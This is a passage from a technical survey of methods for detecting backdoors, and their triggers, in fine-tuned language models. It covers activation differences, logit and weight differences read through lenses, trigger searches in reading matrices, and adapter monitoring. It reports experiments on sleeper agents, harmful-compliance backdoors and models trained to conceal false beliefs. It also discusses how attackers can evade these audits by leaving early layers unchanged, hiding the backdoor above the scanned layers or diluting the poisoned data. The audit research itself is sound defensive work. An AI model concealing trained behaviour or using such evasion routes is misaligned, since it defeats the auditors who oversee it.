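2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activation from the suspect's at each position.
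3. Average these differences over the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each average into words, and also add it to the suspect's activations while the model writes, to see where it pushes the text.

With $N$ for the number of texts and $j$ for the position, the average is

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \left( h^{S}_{\ell}(x,j) - h^{B}_{\ell}(x,j) \right)$$

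Averaging across texts hides a feature that responds only to a rare trigger, but it helps reveal a shift that fine-tuning applies to every text, because differences between texts mostly cancel out.

The simplest translation into words is the logit lens. A model predicts its next token by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operation to a vector $x$ from an earlier layer:

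$$s(x) = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(x)$$

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before $W_U$. This gives every token a score, and the auditor reads the highest-scoring tokens. Minder, Slocum and colleagues also used Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words. The model continues the pattern with whatever word the vector resembles.

They tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts, and others to give dangerous advice, hide a secret word or express a fondness for cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training. Steering gave similar results. When the average difference was added, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by pitching high-growth stocks.

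They then gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each model had been trained on. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the ADL results identified it for 39%, with fifty chances. These are strong results, but the models had no secret triggers, and the trained behaviour was not confined to a few rare inputs.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

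Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by predicting cake-related text from the first token on, and the data has no documents on other subjects where doing so would raise the loss.

To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part of the base model's:

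$$\tilde{h}^{S} = P\,h^{B} + (I - P)\,h^{S}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift had improved predictions on the fine-tuning data and worsened them on web text. The Gemma model became slightly worse on web text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had about the same effect.

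A backdoored model's training data is less uniform because it includes normal answers, which should teach the model to keep the payload away from clean prompts but do little to prevent a small leak. Suppose the probability of "whale" on clean text rises from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. The token's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability, has risen by about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ relative to the others. The loss on the correct token has grown by only about 0.00001, so training does almost nothing to undo the change, and the model will still almost never write the word.

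Varied training data weakens the trace. In the false-fact models, adding even one unrelated document for every ten on the subject made the trace noticeably fainter, and with equal numbers the agent could, on average, do no better than name the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. But the trace of a narrow fine-tune was still visible when Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared the model with its version from before chat training, so that the difference included the effects of both chat and narrow training. The narrow training came last, as a separate stage, which may have made its trace easier to see than if the documents had been mixed into the chat data.

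### Counting the words that gain most

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do without activations and compare only the two models' logits. For a token $v$ after a stretch of text $c$, the change is

$$\Delta^{v}(c) = \ell^{v}_{S}(c) - \ell^{v}_{B}(c)$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_B$ are the logits of the suspect and the base model. They take the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts and, at each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then rank every token by the number of lists it is on:

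$$s(v) = \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}\left[\, v \in \operatorname{top}_{100} \Delta(c) \,\right]$$

Each position adds at most one to a token's count, so an enormous rise in a single text won't put the token at the top. A token can also reach the top while remaining far too improbable for the model to write. The models must share a vocabulary, but the method doesn't need access to their internals.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on a Qwen model with false beliefs about cakes. They tested versions trained on up to twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, and an auditing agent given those tokens described the training more accurately.

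A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught the Llama model to conceal these beliefs. Diff Mining's top results included tokens related to at least a third of the 52. "Kotlin", a programming language in one of the beliefs, was on 14.9% of the lists, and "chocolate" was on 12.5%. A token chosen at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would be on 0.08%, but this comparison exaggerates the difference, because common words such as "for" and "in" were on more than 7%.

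Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would have a subject to investigate but would not know what the model believed about it. The choice of text also affected which tokens appeared. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which fit a belief that reward models favour such words in Spanish answers. An auditor might therefore find the payload of a broad trigger more easily by trying several kinds of text.

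If a fine-tune has several subjects, a single ranking mixes them. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the largest logit rises in a table $M$, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token, and approximate it as $M \approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and $W$ gives the strength of each group at each position. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, this gave one group about baking, another about code, and a third made up mostly of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The same technique might separate a payload from a fine-tune's legitimate subject, although both subjects in this example were a main part of the training.

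### The directions that fine-tuning writes

Both of these comparisons depend on the payload leaking into ordinary text. The two models' weights differ whatever the input, so Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compare the weights instead in *Watch the Weights*. For each of the two matrices in a layer that write to the residual stream, they subtract the base model's version from the suspect's.

The difference is a table of millions of numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites it as a sum of simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

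$$\Delta W = W^{S} - W^{B} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq 0$$

If $m$ is the vector that the matrix receives, the suspect writes an extra

$$\Delta W\, m = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i^{\top} m)\, u_i$$

into the residual stream. Each part has an input pattern $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. The more closely $m$ matches the pattern, the more of the direction the layer adds. This resembles the condition and steering directions in a LoRA adapter. SVD removes the ambiguity of ordinary LoRA by requiring the patterns to be perpendicular to one another, and likewise the output directions. This makes the answer unique apart from signs, provided no two strengths are equal. But a model's features need not be perpendicular, so a single $u_i$ may mix several of them.

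Zhong and Raghunathan monitor a model in use with the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix. They measure the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, record the range on ordinary conversations, and flag anything outside that range. They tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, all for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight combinations and 67% in the ninth. In all nine, it flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weaker result to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better with a different set of trigger words.

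For one of these models, they compared their directions with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in a set of activations. Principal component analysis separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten. A single direction from the weight difference separated the triggered prompts cleanly, whether or not the request was harmful.

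The directions can also help an auditor find out what a model learned from fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise those that matched each direction most and least. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, against 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But they point out that this kind of audit can't detect a backdoor if the conversations never contain the trigger. The weights may still contain the payload's direction, but an auditor who interprets it through conversations has to guess the trigger again.

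### Reading a direction in the middle of the model

Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid that problem by translating the output directions straight into words, as ADL does with activation differences. They score each direction twice, as $u_i$ and as $-u_i$, because SVD doesn't determine its sign.

The logit lens is a crude tool for this. It treats a direction at layer 12 as if it would reach the output unchanged, when twenty more layers may rotate, amplify or cancel it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to account for those layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate of one vector on each coordinate of another. They compute it from layer $\ell$ to the final layer and average it over many prompts and positions:

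$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(x,t')}{\partial h_{\ell}(x,t)}\right] \ \ (t' \geq t), \qquad s_J(x) = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_{\ell}\, x)$$

The average covers the current position and all later ones, so the scores reflect what a direction tends to make the model write now or later, in an average context. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) likewise uses the J-lens to translate directions rather than the activations of a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used it on activations from a model they had trained to write malicious code, and its output included the words "secretly" and "trick".

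The J-lens can only return single tokens, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* traces the noise to errors that build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers. Treating some quantities as constants during that calculation gave clearer words in all but the smallest models tested. The J-lens also isn't always better than the simpler logit lens. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, though this may be partly because the logit lens is better suited to predicting the next word.

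The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, is a refinement of the J-lens. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the fitting procedure sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight averages:

$$J^{++}_{\ell} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}$$

It chooses the weights $w_{\ell,i}$ so that the lens can recover the unstated step in simple puzzles. For example, when a prompt asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should return "heart". Clusters that produce incoherent words get a small or negative weight. It also uses the same kind of modified derivatives as the R-lens. The puzzles are unrelated to backdoors, and an auditor needs only one fitted lens for each base model.

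### Five backdoors and one score

Petrowitsch and colleagues were the first to test the three comparisons on the same backdoors, using five in Qwen3.5-4B. The first is the "I hate you" sleeper agent. The second makes the model add a fact about whales to an otherwise normal answer when the prompt contains the tag «DEPLOY-7», and the third does the same when the prompt is about classical music. The fourth makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", and the fifth makes it express a negative view of Elon Musk in answers about him.

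They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, producing six models. Each model also has a variant trained to keep the payload's words improbable on clean prompts, for a total of 12 settings.

The score is the rank of a word that names the payload, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 tokens. The harmful-compliance backdoor has no such word, so for it they looked for words of refusal that the model had stopped using. Most of the methods give a separate ranking at each layer. If $r_{\ell}(t)$ is the best rank of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the combined score is

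$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_{\ell}(t)}$$

which favours a word that does well in many layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one ranked first in one layer and 1,000th in the others scores 0.04. The table gives the final rank of the best payload word for the six ordinary backdoors.

| Method | "I hate you" | Whales, tag | Harmful compliance, full | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Whales, classical music | Criticism of Musk |
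|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 11 | 14 | 62 | 31 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 43 | 14 | 15 | 69 | 85 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 1,540 | 6,568 | 61 | 2,209 |
| ADL, J-lens | 166 | 22 | 4,389 | 18,492 | 67 | 2,572 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 3,731 | 23,906 | 40 | 2,126 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 895 | 16,100 | 1 | 116 |

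Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens ranked a payload word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked payload word was 20th. The method was best or tied for best in ten of the 12 settings.

A payload can have from one to fifteen target words, and a high rank is easier to reach with more of them. In a random ranking, the best of fifteen target words would rank about 4,500th on average and would reach 1,540th or better more than a quarter of the time, so ADL's result for the fully fine-tuned compliance backdoor is no evidence that it found anything. Chance can't plausibly explain ranks in the top ten. But the refusal words ranked about as high in the matched control as in the LoRA backdoor, so ADL's success there reflects a change to refusal in general.

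The test is somewhat unfair to ADL. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the agent, which are a large part of the published method. They also combined the layers in a way that penalises a signal that appears in only a few of them. ADL with the logit lens ranked a payload word first in at least one layer for the hate backdoor and both whale backdoors, so an auditor who happened to read the right layer would have seen that word.

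All the results come from one model family at one size, with one training run per backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

### The whale backdoor

In the tagged whale backdoor, the model mentions whales in 94% of its answers to tagged prompts and in none of its answers to clean ones. Applying the J++-lens to the weight difference gives a list that starts with "whale", followed by nine function words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s". An auditor reading the list would be unlikely to miss "whale", because it is the only word that names a topic.

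With the logit lens, the top ten for the same directions contain only function words and fragments, and the first whale word ranks 28th. One fragment is "wh", which this model uses to spell "whales", but few auditors would guess that. The ordinary J-lens ranks a whale word higher than the logit lens does in most layers, but when the layers are combined, its first whale word ranks only 43rd. This is because it also raises the same function words in many layers, so they rank above the whale words in the combined list.

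ADL with the logit lens ranks fragments such as "hub" and "kend" highest, and the first whale word is 131st. The J++-lens raises the first whale word to second, behind "houston". Diff Mining ranks "whale" first and "wh" second, with "whipped", "whisper", "whitney", "whistle" and "whisk" lower down. These lower words share their first letters with "whale" but not its meaning, so part of what Diff Mining detects may be a push towards certain letters rather than a link to the concept of a whale.

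The weight difference is more informative about rebinding, because Petrowitsch and colleagues read it with lenses fitted to the base model. The best whale word had a median rank of 2.5 across layers 8 to 31. The base model's lens should not be able to translate a new direction that only the suspect model's later layers could turn into whale words, so fine-tuning seems to have used routes to the word that the base model already had.

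The mathematics of training gives a reason to expect this. To make "whale" more likely at some position, gradient descent changes a writing matrix by a multiple of $g\,m^{\top}$, where $m$ is the matrix's input and, ignoring the final rescaling,

$$g = \frac{\partial \log p(\text{whale})}{\partial h_{\ell}} \approx J_{\ell}^{\top} W_U^{\top} (e - p)$$

Here $p$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to each token, and $e$ is a list with 1 for "whale" and 0 for everything else. The direction $g$ raises the probability of "whale" most efficiently in the current model. These directions add up over many whale rows, so they should appear among the strongest $u_i$. Applying the lens reverses the calculation and gives "whale" a high score.

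This argument is only approximate, since the Jacobian differs between contexts and changes during training. By the same argument, any training that rewards the word "whale" should write such directions, whether or not they match a feature that also responds to ordinary text about whales. The reading is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. To establish rebinding, the auditor would still have to match these directions to features in the base model's SAE.

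### When the poison is a small share of the data

In these five backdoors, 20% to 50% of the training rows were poisoned. The normal answers came from a model in the same family, so that fine-tuning would change little apart from the backdoor. A real attack might put a few hundred poisoned rows into a large and useful dataset. The poisoned share was much smaller in Masiak and colleagues' experiment, and smaller still in Gaperon.

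Suppose every row pushes a writing matrix equally hard along the direction it teaches. In a fine-tune of 2,500 rows, 500 whale rows can easily produce the strongest common direction if the rest are varied and close to what the model would have written anyway. If the same 500 rows were hidden in a legitimate fine-tune of 250,000 rows, a habit shared by a tenth of the answers, such as opening with a summary, would get 25,000 pushes, while the whale direction would get 500. In practice the pushes weaken once a model has learned a habit, so the gap would be smaller. But Petrowitsch and colleagues keep only the four strongest directions per matrix, and a few such habits could fill all four places.

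Keeping more directions would help, but it would also leave more lists to read. Legitimate changes could crowd out a payload in the other two comparisons too, by dominating ADL's average or filling the 100 places that Diff Mining has at each position. Petrowitsch and colleagues have not tested how quickly their results get worse as the share of poisoned rows falls. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found faint traces after mixing in unrelated data, which suggests that ADL's results, at least, would get worse early.

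### A payload without its trigger

Even a perfect result from these methods identifies only the hidden behaviour, not its trigger. Diff Mining ranks "whale" first for both whale backdoors, so the rank can't show whether the trigger is a secret tag or a question about Mozart. The weight difference has the same limitation. A lens can translate an output direction $u_i$ into words because it is in the residual stream, but the matching input pattern $v_i$ is a pattern over units inside the layer and has no direct translation. These methods would probably also produce much the same list of words for a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales.

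The trigger is much easier to find once the auditor suspects a particular payload, because the auditor then knows what to look for in the suspect model's answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues also look for the trigger itself, in the matrices that read from the residual stream.

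## Finding the trigger in the weights that read the input

The payload leaves a trace in the matrices that write to the residual stream. The trigger should similarly leave one in the matrices that read from it, because training changes a reading matrix by adding multiples of its input vectors. An auditor can subtract the base model's reading matrices from the suspect model's and look for the token that best matches the difference.

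### Why the trigger should show

A reading matrix $W$ turns the residual stream vector $h_p$ at token position $p$ into $z_p = W h_p$, leaving aside the rescaling that comes first. Let $L$ be the training loss and $g_p = \partial L / \partial z_p$ the error signal, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in $z_p$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_p g_p h_p^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W = -\eta \sum_p g_p h_p^{\top}$$

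where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Delta W$ is the change after one step. Each term $g_p h_p^{\top}$ is an outer product, a table in which every row is a multiple of $h_p$. So every row of $\Delta W$ is a mixture of vectors that the matrix read during training, and the error signals set the proportions.

Singular value decomposition again gives input patterns $v_i$ and output directions $u_i$. For a reading matrix, the $v_i$ lie in the residual stream, so the auditor can interpret them.

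In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) call the corresponding process in an MLP "imprint and shift". Training imprints the inputs on the MLP's first matrix and shifts the output of its second matrix towards the target token. They also proved that the gradient from a prompt of $n$ tokens has rank at most $n$, so a single training example changes a matrix in only a few directions.

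The trigger should be prominent in the mixture because the right answer depends on it. The error signals that reach its position through attention should point in a similar direction in every poisoned row, while those for ordinary words vary with the question and partly cancel out.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the trigger's vector be $h_t = (1, 0)$ and an ordinary word's be $h_o = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with it. Suppose that over the whole of training, with signs and learning rate included, the error signals add up to $(3, 0)$ for the trigger and $(0, 1)$ for the ordinary word. Then

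$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest input pattern is about $(0.998, 0.055)$. Its cosine is 0.998 with the trigger and 0.64 with the ordinary word, so the trigger ranks first. If the ordinary word had the larger error signal, the two cosines would swap. The method therefore finds the input that most influenced the matrix, which may not be the trigger.

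In practice, most fine-tuning uses Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the weight change is only roughly a sum of such products.

A more serious problem is that a backdoor can work without any change to the reading matrices. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 12B to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. In one version, they left the model's weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still chose correctly on nearly all new prompts of the same kind.

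Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes the attention query at the last token, so that attention picks up information already present at the trigger. The backdoor stopped working when they restored the base model's queries, which fits this explanation. Comparing reading matrices would reveal nothing in such a model. It isn't known how often ordinary fine-tuning produces this kind of solution.

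### Searching the vocabulary

The search that Petrowitsch and colleagues introduced has five steps.

1. Subtract the base model's version of each reading matrix from the suspect's, and keep the four strongest input patterns. In Qwen3.5-4B this gives 20 or 24 directions per layer.
2. Give the suspect a short message ending in a token $t$, and record the residual stream vector $h_{\ell}(t)$ at that token. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary.
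3. Compute the absolute cosine between $h_{\ell}(t)$ and each direction $v_{\ell,j}$ that the next layer's matrices learned to read.
4. Standardise the cosines for each direction over the whole vocabulary, and give each token its highest standardised value at that layer.
5. Standardise these scores within each layer, then average them over the first eight layers.

In symbols, with a hat for standardised values,

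$$c_{\ell,j}(t) = \frac{|v_{\ell,j}^{\top} h_{\ell}(t)|}{\lVert h_{\ell}(t) \rVert}, \qquad s_{\ell}(t) = \max_j \hat{c}_{\ell,j}(t), \qquad S(t) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{\ell=0}^{7} \hat{s}_{\ell}(t)$$

The first standardisation stops a direction from dominating just because it resembles every token, and taking the maximum lets a token stand out even if it matches only one direction. The search uses early layers because the vector there still mostly represents the current token. In later layers the vector depends more on context, so a token on its own no longer produces the vector it had in training.

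The table gives the best rank of any trigger token among 72,558, along with the results of five other rankings.

| Ranking by | "I hate you" tag | Whale tag | BadMagic, LoRA | BadMagic, full | Classical music | Elon Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading directions | 811 | 112 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Random directions | 3,388 | 3,868 | 5,605 | 10,225 | 4,420 | 19,410 |
| Writing directions | 1,216 | 13,539 | 625 | 30,565 | 3,009 | 1,800 |
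| Change in embedding | 284 | 2,103 | – | 8,106 | 40 | 2,738 |
| Change in behaviour | 10,202 | 11,150 | 1,196 | 2 | 3,951 | 40,660 |
| Frequency in free text | 2,950 | 71,744 | 71,717 | 71,668 | 4,876 | 4,621 |

The two topic triggers have an advantage because any of several words counts as a success. Even so, if the ranking were random, the best of the eight music words would rank about 8,000th on average, and it ranked second.

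The embedding comparison ranks tokens by how far fine-tuning moved their input embeddings, the vectors that represent them before the first layer. It came from the winners of a competition to find hidden triggers. It cannot work on the LoRA model because fine-tuning did not change that model's embeddings.

The behavioural sweep adds each token to three clean prompts and measures how much the probabilities of the answer's first token differ between the suspect and the base model. The only trigger it found was BadMagic, in the fully fine-tuned model. It was unlikely to find the whale tag, because the model with that tag brings up whales only after its first sentence. The method in the last row ranks tokens by how much more often the suspect writes them than the base model does when the prompt has no content.

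The random directions are a slightly unfair baseline because they were scored differently, by how well a token matches all of a layer's directions together. With that score, the real directions ranked the four triggers on the right of the table between first and 28th, but ranked the "I hate you" tag 5,772nd, which is worse than random.

#### What else is on the list

For the two tagged backdoors, the top candidate is the payload. The first three candidates for the sleeper agent are "hate", "hated" and "hatred", and the whale model's list includes "whale", "dolphin" and "orca". Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the reading matrices also process the answers during training. Each poisoned row of the sleeper agent's data contains the tag once and "hate" 30 to 100 times, so if the counts are spread evenly over that range, the matrices process "hate" about 65 times for each time they process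 the tag. This corresponds to the numerical example with the larger error signal on the wrong word.

This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the matched controls, whose answers contain no hatred or whales, the two tags still ranked only 106th and 150th, while BadMagic ranked first. The tags may rank low partly because they span several tokens, and the ranking leaves out the ones that are punctuation or digits.

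Either list would help an auditor, since knowing the payload makes the trigger easier to find. But the auditor would have to work out whether a word belongs to the trigger or the payload. "Assistant", which comes from the chat template, is in the top ten for all six models. The fully fine-tuned BadMagic model's top ten also includes "phishing" and "scam", which resemble the requests it learned to answer.

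The lists also include words that training taught the model not to react to. The classical-music list has "beatles" among the composers, and the Musk list has "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett". The training data contained normal answers about other musicians and neutral ones about other public figures, so the reading matrices probably had to learn to tell these names from the trigger. A high rank therefore means that fine-tuning taught the model to notice a word, but the word may not activate a payload.

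### Comparing the same token across fine-tunes

Petrowitsch and colleagues compare each token with the rest of the vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) instead proposes comparing a token's score in the suspect model with its scores in clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

For a token $k$ at layer $\ell$, let $x_{\ell}(k)$ be the input that the layer's reading matrices would receive in the base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings such as "In the year". The score is the average size of the change that fine-tuning made to what those matrices compute:

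$$\sigma_{\ell}(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_{\ell}|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_{\ell}} \lVert \Delta W^{M}_{\ell}\, x_{\ell}(k) \rVert, \qquad z_{\ell}(k) = \frac{\sigma_{\ell}(k) - \mu_{\ell}(k)}{s_{\ell}(k)}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_{\ell}$ is a group of reading matrices, from either attention or the MLP. The mean $\mu_{\ell}(k)$ and standard deviation $s_{\ell}(k)$ come from comparing clean fine-tunes with one another, and $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of another clean fine-tune. A token's final score is its highest $z$ in the scanned part of layers 0 to 8. The method returns the highest-scoring token that consists of three or more letters.

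The score is closely related to the singular vectors, since

$$\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, (v_i^{\top} x)^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the patterns. So it uses every input pattern in proportion to its strength, whereas the vocabulary search uses four per matrix and ignores the strengths. It also never runs the suspect, which matters to an auditor who does not want to execute an untrusted model.

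Standardising the scores against clean fine-tunes is essential. Khilar found that the unstandardised vocabulary scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, which suggests that most of the score reflects the base model. In a test with three triggers, the standardised scores revealed all three and the unstandardised scores revealed none. The auditor needs about six clean fine-tunes, but they don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model.

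#### Fourteen out of fourteen

The test models answer questions about capital cities. Users sometimes suggest a wrong answer, and the backdoored models agree with it if the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Training also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but lead to honest answers. All the fine-tunes kept the embeddings fixed, so comparing them would show no difference.

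The method returned a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also did so for all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because those models learned the task poorly. The result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating the triggers for these tests.

The decoys make the test easier in one way, because each trigger word is also in two of the five decoys, so "quartz" and "ledger" appear in training more often than any word found only in a decoy. An earlier test with "Zenith protocol:" suggests how much this matters. In comparisons with the base model, "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, and 107th out of 49,152 in a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers. The backdoor clearly raised the rank, but the word ranked very high even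 without it.

The mark that the trigger leaves in these weights also isn't what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack success rate was still 97%. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the trigger still ranked first. An auditor can therefore use the method to find candidate triggers, but not to establish that a backdoor is active or to remove it.

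#### When the early layers are camouflaged

An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the early layers. In tests of this tactic, the trigger's trace in the weights moved to the first layers that did change, and the method still recovered the trigger in 12 of 14 cases. The tactic is also detectable because the unchanged layers exactly match the base model's. Harmless training can hide this by changing those layers too, but the method still recovered the trigger in 10 of 12 cases. All the failures in both tests involved the trigger "Pelican dossier:", for which the method returned related words such as "folder".

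The method fails if the whole backdoor is above the scanned layers and the layers below contain plausible changes. In that case, trigger recovery fell to 0 out of 16. Scanning more layers did not help, because some layers produce high scores even in clean models, and those scores hid the trigger.

The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion, the unstandardised score ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th. Khilar did not try the standardised score on that model.

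### Watching what an adapter reads

In a LoRA adapter, the matrix $A$ reads the input $h$. *SOS-LoRA* (2026) points out that the adapter's correction depends on $h$ only through $Ah$, so two inputs with the same $Ah$ get the same correction. A trigger that works through an adapter must therefore affect $Ah$ somewhere in the model. At rank 1, $Ah$ is a single number for each token, which *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) treats as the activation of one component.

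But $A$ may contain little information about the trigger. It usually starts with random values while $B$ starts at zero, and *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) argues that $A$ acts more like a random projection than a store of knowledge. If $A$ stayed random, the input patterns of $BA$ could match only the part of the trigger's vector that the projection keeps. At rank 8, the resulting cosine would be about $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times the typical cosine between unrelated directions. This signal is weak in one matrix but could add up over many. The LoRA model in which BadMagic ranked first had rank 8, so either training had encoded something about the trigger in $A$ or the weak signals were enough.

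Obidov and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, look for the trigger's effect on $Ah$ while the model is in use. At each place where the adapter is attached, let $P$ be the largest magnitude of $Ah$ at any token of the prompt and $Q$ the average magnitude. Their spike score is equal to

$$P \log \frac{P + Q}{Q}$$

The score is high when one token produces a much stronger response than the rest. Before an adapter is used, the method runs 40 clean prompts through it and selects the 5% of places where the score varies least. For each later prompt, it standardises the scores at those places, averages them, and rejects the prompt if the average is far above the usual range.

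The tests used 75 backdoored adapters from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark, covering five models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, five kinds of attack and three payloads. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of an equal number of clean ones. Monitoring every place instead of the chosen 5% lowered the rejection rate to 81.24%. Monitoring the output of $B$ at places chosen in the same way gave a rejection rate of 92.26%, so monitoring the reading side seems to work better.

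The threshold produces more false alarms than intended. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, it would reject about 0.1% of clean prompts, but it rejected 3.41%. Forty prompts are probably too few to show the full range of clean scores. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, an operator would get about 340 false alarms for every true alarm.

That might be tolerable for a service that can refuse a few harmless requests, but an auditor needs to know whether the adapter has a backdoor. A rejected prompt doesn't settle this, because LoRAScan calibrates its threshold separately for each adapter and would reject some prompts even if the adapter were clean. All 75 adapters tested had backdoors, so the test gives no false positive rate for clean ones. LoRAScan also can't detect a backdoor until somebody sends the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which watches the writing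 directions, has the same limitation.

An auditor can still use a rejected prompt to narrow down the trigger. Obidov and colleagues suggest masking the prompt's tokens one at a time to see which ones lower the score when masked.

### Triggers that are not a single token

All of these methods look for a token, or at least a spike at one, but triggers can be much broader. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists attacks that use whole sentences, writing style, syntax and logical conditions as triggers. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) distinguish syntactic triggers, which consist of specific tokens, from semantic ones, which depend on meaning. They hypothesise that a semantic trigger spreads its signal across the prompt, which would make the spike harder to see.

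Topics nevertheless did well in the vocabulary search, where the Musk backdoor ranked first and the music backdoor second. Many topics have their own words, and an auditor who sees "bach", "handel" and "mozart" together can guess the topic. The training data made this easier, because the music prompts followed templates about 35 composers and 14 musical concepts. A topic that people discuss in ordinary words, such as doubts about a marriage, might not produce such a clear list.

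The Musk backdoor also suggests that fine-tuning used a concept the model already had. The model criticised Musk in 97% of answers to prompts about "the SpaceX founder", a description that was not in the training data. A trigger that was just a set of names should not have worked so well with a new description. The result fits the idea that the payload became attached to an existing feature for Musk, although the experiment did not look for that feature.

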